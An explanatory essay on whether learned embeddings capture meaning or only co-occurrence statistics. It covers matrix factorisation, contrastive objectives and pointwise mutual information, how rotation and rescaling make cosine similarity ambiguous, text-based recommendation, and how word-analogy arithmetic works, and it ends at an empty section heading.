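# Do learned embeddings capture meaning or only statistical agreement, and what can an auditor check?

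## How paired data become vectors, and what it would take for a vector to mean something

An embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents something in a machine-learning model, such as a film, a viewer, a word, a photograph, or a patient's record. Embeddings range in length from a few dozen numbers to several thousand and are used mainly for comparison. A program multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The total, called the dot product, is a score for how well the two things go together. Streaming services use these scores to rank films, and advertising platforms use them to pick audiences.

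Engineers used to design the numbers in a vector by hand. In representation learning, they train a model to produce them instead. Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton (2020) note in *Contrastive Representation Learning* that nobody has a straightforward, measurable target for a good representation, because what counts as good depends on later tasks. So engineers train on something they can measure. They collect things that occurred together, such as a viewer and a film she watched, and adjust the numbers until those pairs score high and other pairs score lower. An agreement objective is any training goal of this kind. It doesn't specify what a film is about or what a word refers to. The resulting vectors are still very useful, perhaps because they capture what the data are about, or perhaps because knowing which things occur together is enough for most tasks.

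### A table of viewers and films

Suppose a streaming service has four viewers and four films, and records only who watched what.

| | Heist film 1 | Heist film 2 | Wedding comedy | Ghost story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Matrix factorisation gives every viewer and every film a short vector, chosen so that the dot products of viewer and film vectors are as close as possible to the entries in the table. In this example, vectors of two numbers are enough. Both heist films have the vector (1, 0), and the wedding comedy and the ghost story have (0, 1). Ana and Ben have (1, 0), Cleo has (0, 1) and Dev has (1, 1). Dev's score for the ghost story is then 1×0 + 1×1 = 1, Ana's is 0, and all sixteen scores match the table.

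At this size the method saves nothing. But a service with a million viewers and 10,000 films has a table of ten billion cells, and with 100 numbers per viewer and per film it stores about 101 million numbers instead. So few numbers can reproduce so many cells only if films with similar audiences get similar vectors. The dot products also give scores for films a viewer has not seen, and the service uses those scores to make recommendations. Engineers call this collaborative filtering, which means recommending from patterns in who chose what, without looking at the items. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) described the method for film ratings in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*. They wrote that one entry in the vector may correspond to something recognisable, such as depth of character development or quirkiness, or to nothing that anyone can interpret.

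The toy table shows why it is hard to tell by looking whether vectors capture meaning. The wedding comedy and the ghost story share a vector, though all they have in common is Cleo and Dev. The two heist films also share a vector, but that isn't enough to conclude that the method has found a genre.

### Telling real pairs from random ones

Recommenders are one case of something more general. A positive pair is any two data points that training treats as belonging together. It can be a viewer and a film, two films with a viewer in common, a word and its neighbour in a sentence, or two altered copies of one photograph. Contrastive learning trains an encoder, the part of the model that produces the vectors, to tell positive pairs from randomly matched ones. Le-Khac and his co-authors give the usual form of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

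$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,y)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(x,y_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $x$ is one item and $y$ its true partner. The sum in the denominator runs over the true partner and a batch of random alternatives, and the fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true partner among these candidates. The score $s$ is a dot product, often taken after scaling both vectors to length one, which makes it the cosine of the angle between them, or cosine similarity. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in score affect the probability. With three random alternatives scoring 0, a true partner scoring 2 and $\tau = 1$, the probability is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. If the true partner's score rises to 3, the probability rises to 0.87 and the loss falls to 0.14. Training repeatedly makes small changes of this sort for millions of pairs.

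### The score at the optimum

The scores that the best possible training would produce are easiest to work out for a yes-or-no version of the task. For every real pair, the trainer mixes in $k$ pairs matched at random. The model gives a pair with score $s$ the probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ of being real.

Take one particular pair $(x, y)$. It turns up as a real pair with frequency $p(x,y)$. It turns up among the random pairs with frequency $k\,p(x)\,p(y)$, since random matching makes the two sides independent. Its contribution to the objective, which training tries to make large, is therefore

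$$p(x,y)\,\log\sigma(s) \;+\; k\,p(x)\,p(y)\,\log\sigma(-s).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $p(x,y)\,\sigma(-s) = k\,p(x)\,p(y)\,\sigma(s)$. Because $\sigma(s)/\sigma(-s) = e^s$, this rearranges to

$$s \;=\; \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} \;-\; \log k.$$

The first term is called pointwise mutual information (PMI). It is the logarithm of the ratio of how often two things occur together to how often they would by chance. A positive PMI means that the presence of one makes the other more likely, a negative PMI means that it makes the other less likely, and zero means that the two are independent, as *What the Vec?* (Allen, Balažević and Hospedales) explains for words.

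Now some numbers. Out of 1,000 viewers, 100 have seen film A and 100 have seen film B. If the two choices had nothing to do with each other, about 10 people would have seen both. In fact 40 have. The joint frequency is 0.04, the product of the separate frequencies is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.39. With one random pair per real pair ($k = 1$) the ideal score is 1.39. With five it is 1.39 − 1.61 = −0.22, and since every other score drops by the same 1.61, no ranking changes. (Software that counts pairs of films, where this example counts viewers, gets a slightly different figure. If everybody has seen exactly $m$ films the ratio is $4m/(m-1)$, which for 50 films each gives a logarithm of 1.41.)

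In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, derived this result for word2vec, then a very popular program for making word vectors. Word2vec slides a window along a text, treats each word and its neighbours as positive pairs, and draws $k$ random neighbours for contrast. Nobody had worked out what quantity it was optimising until Levy and Goldberg showed that the optimal dot product of a word's vector and a neighbour's vector is PMI minus log $k$. Word2vec was therefore factorising a table of these values without writing the table down. Barkan and Koenigstein (2016), in *Item2Vec*, applied the method to shopping baskets and other sets of items chosen together, where it works even without a record of who chose them. *Co-Factorization Model for Collaborative Filtering with Session-based Data* (2021) states the same formula for items, including the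 shift by log $k$.

The multiple-choice loss, called InfoNCE, gives nearly the same result. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced it, proves that the exponential of the best score is proportional to the ratio of $p(y \mid x)$ to $p(y)$, however many random alternatives the trainer uses. The constant of proportionality can differ from one $x$ to the next, because adding 5 to the score of every candidate for one $x$ leaves the loss unchanged. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives the best score for both tasks, which is PMI plus a single constant for the yes-or-no task and PMI plus a constant that may depend on $x$ for the multiple-choice task. A temperature other than 1 also rescales the scores.

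Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, removed the slack by adding what amounts to a "none of these" answer. Their estimates of statistical dependence became much more accurate, but the vectors did no better on later tasks. They conclude that contrastive training is best understood as factorising PMI, and that accurately measuring the total shared information is irrelevant to it.

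All of this holds at the optimum and with enough capacity, and real systems have neither. Levy and Goldberg trained on 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533. For $k = 1$, vectors of 100 numbers left the objective 31.4% away from its best value, and vectors of 1,000 numbers left it 7.4% away. Common pairs count many times in the objective and rare pairs seldom do, so when capacity is limited, the fit to rare pairs suffers first. A pair that never occurs together has a log ratio of minus infinity, which no finite vectors can reach.

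The shortfall can also help. Levy and Goldberg found that a method could come closer to the optimum and still do worse on some language tests, so some of the vectors' usefulness comes from compression. This complicates the claim that embeddings are "just co-occurrence counts." Training aims at the log ratio, but the resulting vectors are a lossy summary of it, and a summary can bring out regularities that are scattered across the raw table.

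### Swapping the titles for codes

The training objective depends only on the vectors and the frequencies $p(x,y)$, $p(x)$ and $p(y)$, so it uses no other information about the films. Suppose we replace each title in the viewing log with its own random code. The frequencies stay the same, so any set of vectors that was best before is still best, and the row for the first heist film now belongs to, say, Q7731. If we also keep the same random starting values and order of training examples, the final numbers will be identical to the last digit. The same would be true if the log recorded brands of soup instead of films, as long as people bought the soup in the same combinations.

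For most of the past two decades, recommender systems have identified items by arbitrary integers, which "carry no semantic information" (Li, Salah and colleagues, 2026, *IDs That Mean Something*). An ID embedding is a vector that the system looks up using one of these integers.

An ID embedding can carry information about a film's content, but all of it comes from viewers' behaviour. People choose films for what is in them, and two heist films probably share an audience because they are heist films. *Where to Go Next for Recommender Systems?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that price and sales volume probably affect what people click on a clothing site, and that ID embeddings can pick up such properties even though the model has no price field. The pattern of clicks then works as a proxy, a measurable pattern that stands in for a property the system was never given. Neighbourhood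 standing in for race is the best-known example, and such proxies are why deleting a sensitive field from a database may achieve very little.

The alternative is a content encoder, a network that computes the vector from the item's own pixels, text or waveform. The clerk's trick fails here because different pixels give different vectors, and a film can have a vector before anyone has watched it. Yuan and colleagues built recommenders that differed only in this component and compared them on news clicks (630,000 users and 80,000 articles, with the headline as content), clothing purchases (500,000 users and 87,000 items, with the photograph) and comments on short videos (400,000 users and 128,000 videos, with the cover image). When they trained the encoder together with the rest of the system, the content version was about as accurate as the ID version but sometimes needed more than a hundred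 times as much computation. Good recommendations are therefore no evidence that a system has processed the content of the items it recommends.

A content encoder does receive the film, but it is still trained for agreement, so it can learn any visible feature that predicts the pairing. Two crops of one photograph usually share a colour cast, and an encoder could match them on that alone without extracting anything about what the picture shows. The colour cast would then be a shortcut feature, meaning one that satisfies the training goal without being the property people wanted the model to learn. Le-Khac et al. describe the usual remedy, which is to distort the copies' colours and blur, crop and resize them so heavily that low-level cues no longer match. This works for the shortcuts people have thought of, but others may remain.

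Newer systems have started to combine the two designs. In the approach that Li, Salah and their co-authors teach, engineers compute content vectors, cluster them, and identify each item by the resulting string of cluster codes, called a semantic ID. Google, Kuaishou and Meta have used semantic IDs in ranking systems. Recent versions add behavioural signals back in, because codes made from content alone don't capture how people use the items. "Semantic" here means that the identifier depends on content. Whether the identifier means anything in a stronger sense is an open question, and the answer depends on what we require for meaning.

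### Four questions to put to a vector

Take some property, say a film's genre, and a vector that might or might not capture it. Four questions are worth keeping apart:

1. Can someone predict the property from the vector?
2. Does the system's output depend on it?
3. Is there a standard by which the vector could be wrong about it?
4. Can a person name it reliably?

The usual tool for prediction is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and applies a cut-off. A researcher labels some films by genre, trains the probe on the vectors of some of them, and tests it on the rest. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) spells out a strong assumption that people sometimes attach to this method, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can predict it. Few people would defend that version, and a failed probe doesn't show that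 the information is missing from the vector. *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (Li, Sutherland and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two images and an encoder that outputs a single number. If the encoder gives image A the number 0 and image B the number 1, one cut-off separates them. If it instead gives A a random even number between 0 and 20 and B a random odd number between 1 and 21, the number still determines the image, but no single cut-off can separate the two.

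Predicting a property from a vector also doesn't show that the system uses that property. A film's vector might allow near-perfect prediction of its genre while the ranking depends almost entirely on popularity. *Representation in large language models* (2025) restates Harding's 2023 criterion that the system has to use the information to perform its task. Checking this requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the data, the vectors, the model or the output rules. For example, an auditor could remove from the vectors whatever allows the prediction of genre, leave the rest as it was, and see whether the recommendations change.

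People tend to skip the question of error, which old examples from philosophy make clearer than new ones do. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) uses tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age, to illustrate information that needs no mind or purpose. A forester can predict age very well by counting rings, so the rings easily pass by the standard of a probe. If a tree grows two rings in one odd year, the forester's estimate will be one year too high. The tree has made no mistake, because nobody made it to report its age and nothing in it uses the rings as a calendar.

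People treat a thermometer's reading as something that can be wrong. A thermometer hung in full sun may read 35 degrees when the air is at 25. The height of the liquid still matches the liquid's own temperature, so it is fine as information, but the reading is wrong because somebody made the thermometer to show air temperature. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information, which is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history and is always true, from representation, which has something it is meant to represent and can therefore be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers often regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to having content. Teleological theories derive the standard of correctness from a thing's function.

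There seem to be two candidates for the function of a film's vector, and they can conflict. The first comes from training, which fits the vectors to the viewing log. If two films have a log ratio of 1.39 in the log and their vectors give 0.2, the vectors are wrong about who watched what. The second comes from the company, which tells viewers that films are similar when it prints "More like this" above a row of them. By that standard, listing a ghost story under a wedding comedy is an error, even though the vectors in the toy table fit the log perfectly.

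Wu would ask for more. On Wu's account the failure has to register within the system's own organisation, and an outside observer's verdict isn't enough. Embedding vectors fall under what Wu calls statistical encodings, which track a position in a distribution, though Wu allows that other theories may reasonably call them representations. A recommender does register failure of a sort: viewers skip a film that ranked high, and the next round of training lowers its score. But that is once more a failure about watching, and genre doesn't come into it. (For word vectors the matter is more contested, because people dispute whether text alone can tie a word to a thing.)

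*Representation in large language models* drops Harding's criterion that a representation must be capable of misrepresenting, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. That may well be right if the aim is to explain behaviour. But an auditor has a more practical reason to keep asking about misrepresentation, because reporting an error requires saying what would have been correct.

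Koren and colleagues illustrated their method with a map of films on two hypothetical axes, one running from serious to escapist and the other from female-oriented to male-oriented. To name a direction in a real set of vectors, someone has to look at the films at either end and propose a label. The label is reliable only if, at a minimum, a second person who hasn't heard it proposes much the same one and it predicts where the next fifty films will fall. A direction whose label fails these tests can still strongly influence the rankings.

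An auditor's access determines how many of the four questions they can answer. Some auditors see only outputs. They can create accounts, feed in histories and record what the system shows them, to test whether the results depend on something they can vary. This is harder with ID embeddings, because altering the film changes nothing, so they have to alter who appears to have watched it. Others get code and documents, which can reveal what counts as a positive pair, which loss the engineers chose and which output rules apply, but the code will not reveal what the vectors contain, because they are learned from the data. Auditors with access to the weights and vectors can train probes, edit directions and observe the downstream effects. None of these kinds of access necessarily provides a standard for error. That has to come from what the company has said its scores are for, and if it has said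 nothing, the auditor must propose a standard and defend it.

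## Film and product ratings: similarity scores that training does not fix

In October 2006 Netflix published about 100 million star ratings that some 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. It offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. Matrix factorisation became a standard tool in the contest, and Koren, Bell and Volinsky were on the team that won in 2009. Their 2009 article includes a plot of real films as well as the hypothetical map with its "serious versus escapist" axis. The plot positions films by the first two numbers in each film's vector. The first axis runs from lowbrow comedies and horror films for young men to serious dramas with strong female leads, and the second runs from quirky independent films to formulaic blockbusters. They thought that anyone familiar with the films would see a clear meaning in this arrangement.

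The statistician Cosma Shalizi remarks in *Recommender Systems and Collaborative Filtering* (2019), a page of his online notebooks, that people who work on recommenders seem uninterested in interpreting the factors, unlike many others who use factor models. That is reasonable if you only want predictions. But companies also use the vectors to decide which items resemble each other, such as when filling a "More like this" row, and that only makes sense if the geometry of the vectors reliably reflects how similar the items are.

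### Rotation: why no single number has a fixed meaning

In the toy table of viewers and films, both heist films had the vector (1, 0), the wedding comedy and the ghost story had (0, 1), and Dev had (1, 1). If we rotate all the viewer and film vectors by 45 degrees, the heist films move to (0.71, 0.71), the other two films to (−0.71, 0.71), and Dev to (0, 1.41). Dev's score for the ghost story is 0 × (−0.71) + 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, the same as before, and the other fifteen scores don't change either. A dot product depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, which stay the same when both vectors rotate together. In symbols, if $R$ is a rotation and $u$ and $v$ are row vectors, then $(uR)(vR)^\top = uRR^\top v^\top = uv^\top$.

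Before the rotation, the first number in a film's vector could be read as "is a heist film". After it, the second number is the same for all four films, and the first is positive for heist films and negative for the rest. Infinitely many such rotations fit the viewing log equally well, and the usual penalties on large numbers are the same for all of them. So a claim like "the seventh number is quirkiness" describes the coordinates that one training run happened to produce. If the engineers retrain from different starting values, the seventh number could track something else.

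The Netflix plot still has value, because rotation doesn't move the films relative to one another. If a line ran from lowbrow comedy to serious drama before the rotation, it still does afterwards, but in a different direction. A researcher can look for that direction with a linear probe, or can fix the axes by a rule, such as taking the direction along which films differ most as the first axis. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers have tried on product vectors, are a more elaborate way of choosing directions. Someone else can then find the labelled direction again. Rotation also leaves cosine similarity unchanged, so it seems safer to rely on than any single number in a vector.

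### Rescaling: same predictions, different similarities

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that one common way of training leaves the vectors free to stretch as well as rotate, and stretching, unlike rotation, changes the cosines between them. All three worked at Netflix, Kallus jointly with Cornell.

They study a simple linear model. $X$ is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and the model approximates it by $XAB^\top$. The matrices $A$ and $B$ each hold a vector of $k$ numbers for every item. An item's embedding is its row of $B$. A user's embedding is the sum of the $A$-vectors of everything that user has consumed, and the predicted score is the dot product of the two. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large numbers, called regularisation, which discourages the model from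 memorising noise. Steck and his co-authors compare two versions:

$$\min_{A,B}\; \lVert X - XAB^\top\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert AB^\top\rVert^2$$

$$\min_{A,B}\; \lVert X - XAB^\top\rVert^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert XA\rVert^2 + \lVert B\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first objective penalises the product $AB^\top$. The second, which is equivalent to the usual form of matrix factorisation, penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately.

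Now let $D$ be a diagonal matrix, which holds one scaling factor for each coordinate. If we replace $A$ with $AD$ and $B$ with $BD^{-1}$, the product becomes $ADD^{-1}B^\top$, which equals $AB^\top$. Since the first objective contains $A$ and $B$ only through this product, neither the error nor the penalty changes, and every choice of $D$ is equally good. This matters more because the first objective is useful in linear models, where it is equivalent to training with randomly deleted inputs and predicted held-out data better than the second in earlier experiments cited in the paper.

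In a small example, two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), a user has vector (2, 1), and we either multiply or divide the second coordinate by three.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | User | User's scores | Cosine between items | Sum of all squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Items' second number divided by 3 | (1, 1/3) | (1, −1/3) | (2, 3) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
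| Items' second number multiplied by 3 | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 | 24.1 |

All three rows give the user the same recommendations. But the two items are unrelated in the first row, close neighbours in the second and near-opposites in the third. Comparing the items by their plain dot product instead of the cosine doesn't help, because it goes from 0 to 0.89 to −8. Training determines the dot product between a user and an item, but not the dot product between two items. The second objective behaves differently because it penalizes the sum of squares, shown in the last column, which is lower in the first row than in the other two.

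The strangest case in the paper is the full-rank one, where each vector has as many numbers as there are items. For one permitted choice of $D$, all the item vectors are at right angles, so the cosine between any two different items is zero. Anyone looking at the recommendations would miss this, because ranking items for a user by cosine gives the same order as ranking them by dot product. The zero similarities depend on the choice of $D$. A second permitted choice gives different item similarities for the same model, but the similarity between two users then depends only on their raw histories and uses nothing the model learned. Real systems also use far fewer numbers per vector than they have items, so they are not full-rank.

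Steck and colleagues ran a simulation to see what happens with shorter vectors. They used invented data because they knew of no good measure of semantic similarity to test against. They randomly assigned 1,000 items to 5 clusters, made some items much more popular than others, and gave each of 20,000 simulated users their own mix of preferences over the clusters. The users then picked items based on those preferences and the items' popularity. The researchers trained vectors of 50 numbers and drew the cosines between items as heat maps next to the true clusters. Three maps came from different rescalings under the first objective and one from the second. The maps differ greatly, even though the researchers avoided extreme rescalings that the first objective would also have allowed.

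This is good evidence that the choice of scaling matters at realistic vector lengths. It is weaker evidence about which choice is best, because the maps are compared by eye, without a score for how well each one recovers the clusters. The simulation also builds each cluster as a set of items that the same people tend to like. Even a perfect map would therefore show only that cosine had recovered which people choose which items, a weaker result than recovering what the items are about.

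The second objective has a unique solution apart from rotations, so its cosines are unique too. Steck and his co-authors leave open whether these cosines are the best similarities in practice. To avoid the problem, they suggest training on cosine similarity, correcting for popularity before or during training, or comparing the predicted scores instead of the embeddings.

### Two replies from 2026

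Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the derivation but thinks the warning is too broad. If training forces every item vector to have length one, the optimiser can't stretch the coordinates, because that would push vectors off the unit sphere. Many contrastive systems already train this way. Scaling the vectors to length one after training doesn't help, because it leaves their cosines unchanged. The cosine of (1, 1/3) and (1, −1/3), for example, is 0.8 both before and after scaling. Steck and colleagues had already listed training on cosine as a remedy, so they and Bouhsine disagree less than his title suggests.

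Bouhsine's proof has a gap, though it probably doesn't matter much. It assumes that if stretching leaves every vector at length one, the items must all have zeros in the stretched coordinates. But the length can also stay at one if one coordinate grows while another shrinks. For example, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both have length one, and their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50), which still have length one but now have a cosine of 0.5. A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, because its length would become 1.22. In general, with $k$ numbers per vector, $k$ items are enough to rule out every such rescaling, unless they line up in some special way. The gap is therefore unlikely to affect a shop with 50,000 products and 100 numbers per vector.

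So unit-length training makes the cosine a definite property of the fitted model. Bouhsine also claims that the cosines of one family of text encoders, sentence-transformers, reflect "genuine semantic relationships", but this doesn't follow from the theorem, and the paper has no experiment to support it. Unit length also has a drawback for recommenders. A model trained on dot products can represent popularity by giving popular items longer vectors, but a model restricted to unit length has to represent it another way.

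The other reply, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026), extends the problem to any network in which a linear step $W$ follows a hidden vector $h$. Multiplying $h$ by any invertible matrix $D$ and replacing $W$ with $WD^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged. $D$ can mix coordinates as well as stretch them. Cain tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits and on another that classifies photographs. The predictions stayed identical, but the cosine between pairs of hidden vectors changed by an average of 0.13 in the first network and 0.05 in the second.

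The nearest neighbours changed too. Cain compared each item's ten nearest neighbours before and after, dividing the number on both lists by the number on either, and got an average of 0.72 for both networks. Cain reads the digits figure as roughly 28% of neighbours changing, but this is too high. With lists of ten, a ratio of 0.72 means that about 8.4 neighbours stayed and 1.6 were replaced. Cain inserted the matrices by hand, just as Steck and colleagues picked their own rescalings. These experiments therefore show how far similarities can move without affecting the output, but not how far they usually differ between two ordinary training runs, which an auditor would probably care about more. In ordinary training, penalties on separate layers, for example, may already favour some coordinates over others.

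Cain recommends that analysts either use quantities that stay the same under every permitted change of coordinates or state which coordinates they are using. One standard choice is whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions.

This advice is sensible, but it allows more than one answer. A second user in the example above, with the vector (2, −1) in the original coordinates, would have scores of 1 for the first item and 3 for the second. The two items' lists of scores would then be (3, 1) and (1, 3). The cosine between these lists is 0.6 in all three rows of the table, provided that the new user's vector is rescaled along with the rest. Whitening the two item vectors instead gives a cosine of 0 in all three rows. It would give 0 for any two items with two-number vectors that don't lie on the same line through the origin, so the 0 carries no information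 about these two. The 0.6 does reflect something about them, but it depends on which users are included.

Steck and colleagues have shown that fitting the data can leave the similarity of two items completely undetermined. Bouhsine has largely shown how to remove this ambiguity, and Cain has shown that it exists well beyond recommenders. These results don't establish that a score determined by training measures the kind of similarity people have in mind. Contrastive training aims at the log ratio, so a cosine from such a system can be well defined and still describe only shared audiences. If a company tells an auditor that two products have a similarity of 0.8, the auditor should first find out whether training determined that number, and then whether it supports what the company tells its customers.

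### What reviews add to a record of choices

Part of the difficulty is that purchase data record what a person chose but not why. The entry is the same 1 whether someone bought a heist novel for the plot, for a long train journey or as a present for an uncle. With enough purchases, some reasons will show up as patterns, but others never will. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) gives the example of someone who would like to see thoughtful, long history videos but hasn't usually watched them, so nothing in their viewing record points to the wish.

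Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, start from the idea that people have preferences about the features of items rather than the items themselves. A review often names those features, so they tested how well text can replace the usual table of user-item interactions. They compared three descriptions of the same users: that table, a free-form text profile of each user's preferences, and a set of named features that a language model extracted from the profile. For users with little history (the cold-start case), predictors based on text did substantially better than collaborative filtering, and they remained competitive as the histories grew. The named features kept most of the predictive signal in the text, and simple combinations of all three descriptions did best.

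Language models used to be much further behind collaborative filtering. *Zero-Shot Recommendation as Language Modeling* (2021) found that they could compete with matrix factorisation only when there were fewer than 100 users to learn from. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) reported that a model given only people's descriptions of their own tastes could match collaborative filtering for nearly new users. A user's past reviews can also help. In an illustration from *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (2025), adding them to the prompt corrects a model's predicted rating from one star to five.

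The language model may succeed partly because it captures why people like things, but its accuracy could also depend quite heavily on patterns in who likes what. The web is full of people listing what else they enjoyed, and a model trained on it will have absorbed some of the same patterns that collaborative filtering finds in purchase logs. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) cites evidence that item vectors taken from language models can produce strong recommendations, which suggests that pre-trained models already contain something like collaborative signals. The test data may also have been included in the model's training data, a concern that *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) raises.

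Similar texts also don't necessarily reflect similar tastes. An encoder trained to group texts by topic may well place a rave and a savage review of the same film close together. *Bridging Language and Items for Retrieval and Recommendation* (Hou et al., 2026) tested 11 leading language models on recommendation and product search, using a collection of more than 570 million Amazon reviews. The models' ranking had little correlation with their ranking on MTEB, a general benchmark for text embeddings. Someone still has to check what the similarities track when vectors are computed from text instead of purchase records.

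Even so, a user can dispute a line of text such as "dislikes slow openings" if it is false, but can't dispute a seventh coordinate of 0.31 in a rotated, rescaled vector. The auditor can then delete the line and see whether the recommendations change. Cruz and colleagues got their best predictions by combining text with the interaction table, so a company that wants maximum accuracy will probably keep both. Correcting the profile would then leave the user's old clicks in place, and these could go on producing much the same recommendations.

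## Words: co-occurrence and the dispute over reference

A review can add something to a purchase log only because its words are about things the log leaves out, such as plot and pacing. But a program that learns word vectors has no access to those things either. It learns only which words occur near which others in text. Linguists were discussing how much of meaning these patterns could capture well before anyone built a recommender.

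Word vectors are based on the distributional hypothesis, which goes back to the linguists Zellig Harris (1954) and J. R. Firth (1957). Someone who doesn't know the word "ghee" but has read "melt the ghee in a pan" and "rice with a spoonful of ghee" will guess that it is a cooking fat, because "butter" and "oil" appear in the same contexts. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give a modest version of the hypothesis, that people can infer a word's meaning from its contexts. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) attributes a stronger version to Firth, that a word's meaning is defined by "the company it keeps". The ghee example supports only the modest version, since the reader already knows what butter is.

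### How "king minus man plus woman" works

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues reported that word2vec's vectors support a kind of arithmetic. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word to the result is often "queen". This follows from co-occurrence ratios, though it looks like reasoning about royalty and gender.

As Levy and Goldberg showed, the best dot product of a word's vector and a context word's vector is the logarithm of their co-occurrence ratio (their PMI) minus a constant. Adding logarithms multiplies the ratios, and subtracting divides them. So king − man + woman describes a word whose ratio with any context word is king's ratio times woman's, divided by man's. Here are some invented ratios:

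| Context word | man | woman | king | king × woman ÷ man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| beard | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| pregnant | 0.5 | 3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The last column describes a word that often appears near "crown", rarely near "beard" and fairly often near "pregnant". If "queen" has roughly these ratios, its vector will be close to the result. In general the analogy works when, for every context word $c$,

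$$\frac{p(c \mid \text{king})}{p(c \mid \text{queen})} \approx \frac{p(c \mid \text{man})}{p(c \mid \text{woman})}.$$

Word2vec's constant doesn't affect the result, because the sum adds it twice and subtracts it once, leaving the single constant that "queen" also has. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, point out that the arithmetic is exact if the ratios match exactly and the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole PMI table. The arithmetic doesn't depend on word2vec's particular loss either. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) proves that a contrastive-style objective over co-occurrences is sufficient.

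The usual scoring makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it doesn't allow any of the three words in the question as the answer. Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding*, describes a related problem. The method may answer "Switzerland is to Swiss as Cambodia is to what?" with "Cambodian" only because that is the closest word to "Cambodia", whatever the other two words are.

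### Deleting the examples

The arithmetic may work because the text states the relation outright. The web has plenty of sentences that mention Lisbon and Portugal together, and training on those might be why capitals line up with countries. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested this in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* by deleting such sentences from the training text.

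They started with a web corpus of 3 billion words and set aside a fifth of its sentences as spares. For each relation, they deleted every sentence containing both words of a known pair and trained new vectors on the rest. Deletion makes the words rarer, so in another version they replaced each deleted sentence with two spare ones, each containing one word of the pair. A stricter version deleted every sentence containing any two words from the relation's whole list, so that Lisbon never appeared with Spain either. The table gives the percentage of analogies completed correctly. Google and BATS are two standard sets of analogy questions, and each of the other rows shows a single relation from them.

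| | Full text | Pairs deleted | Pairs replaced | Any two listed words deleted | Any two listed words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google average | 51.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| Capitals of the world | 49.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| Family (king, queen) | 91.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| BATS average | 18.3 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 13.3 | 16.0 |
| People's occupations (Plato, philosopher) | 45.1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 12.0 | 34.9 |

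Chiang and colleagues call the loss marginal, which is fair for the BATS averages but less so for capitals, where about a third of the correct answers disappeared. Many of the new errors were near misses. For the Spanish counterpart of Canberra, the vectors trained without the pairs ranked Barcelona and Valencia highest and Madrid fifth. The occupations row shows why the replacement sentences matter. Accuracy fell to 12% when the researchers deleted a million sentences, then recovered to 35% when they restored the words without the pairings. Most of the drop therefore came from having less text about Plato and the others, rather than from the absence of "Plato" near "philosopher".

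So the vectors don't need examples of the relation to record it. Chiang and colleagues suggest that "Madrid" still occurs near words about government buildings, busy cities and Europe, and that this is enough to place it.

### Where the structure comes from

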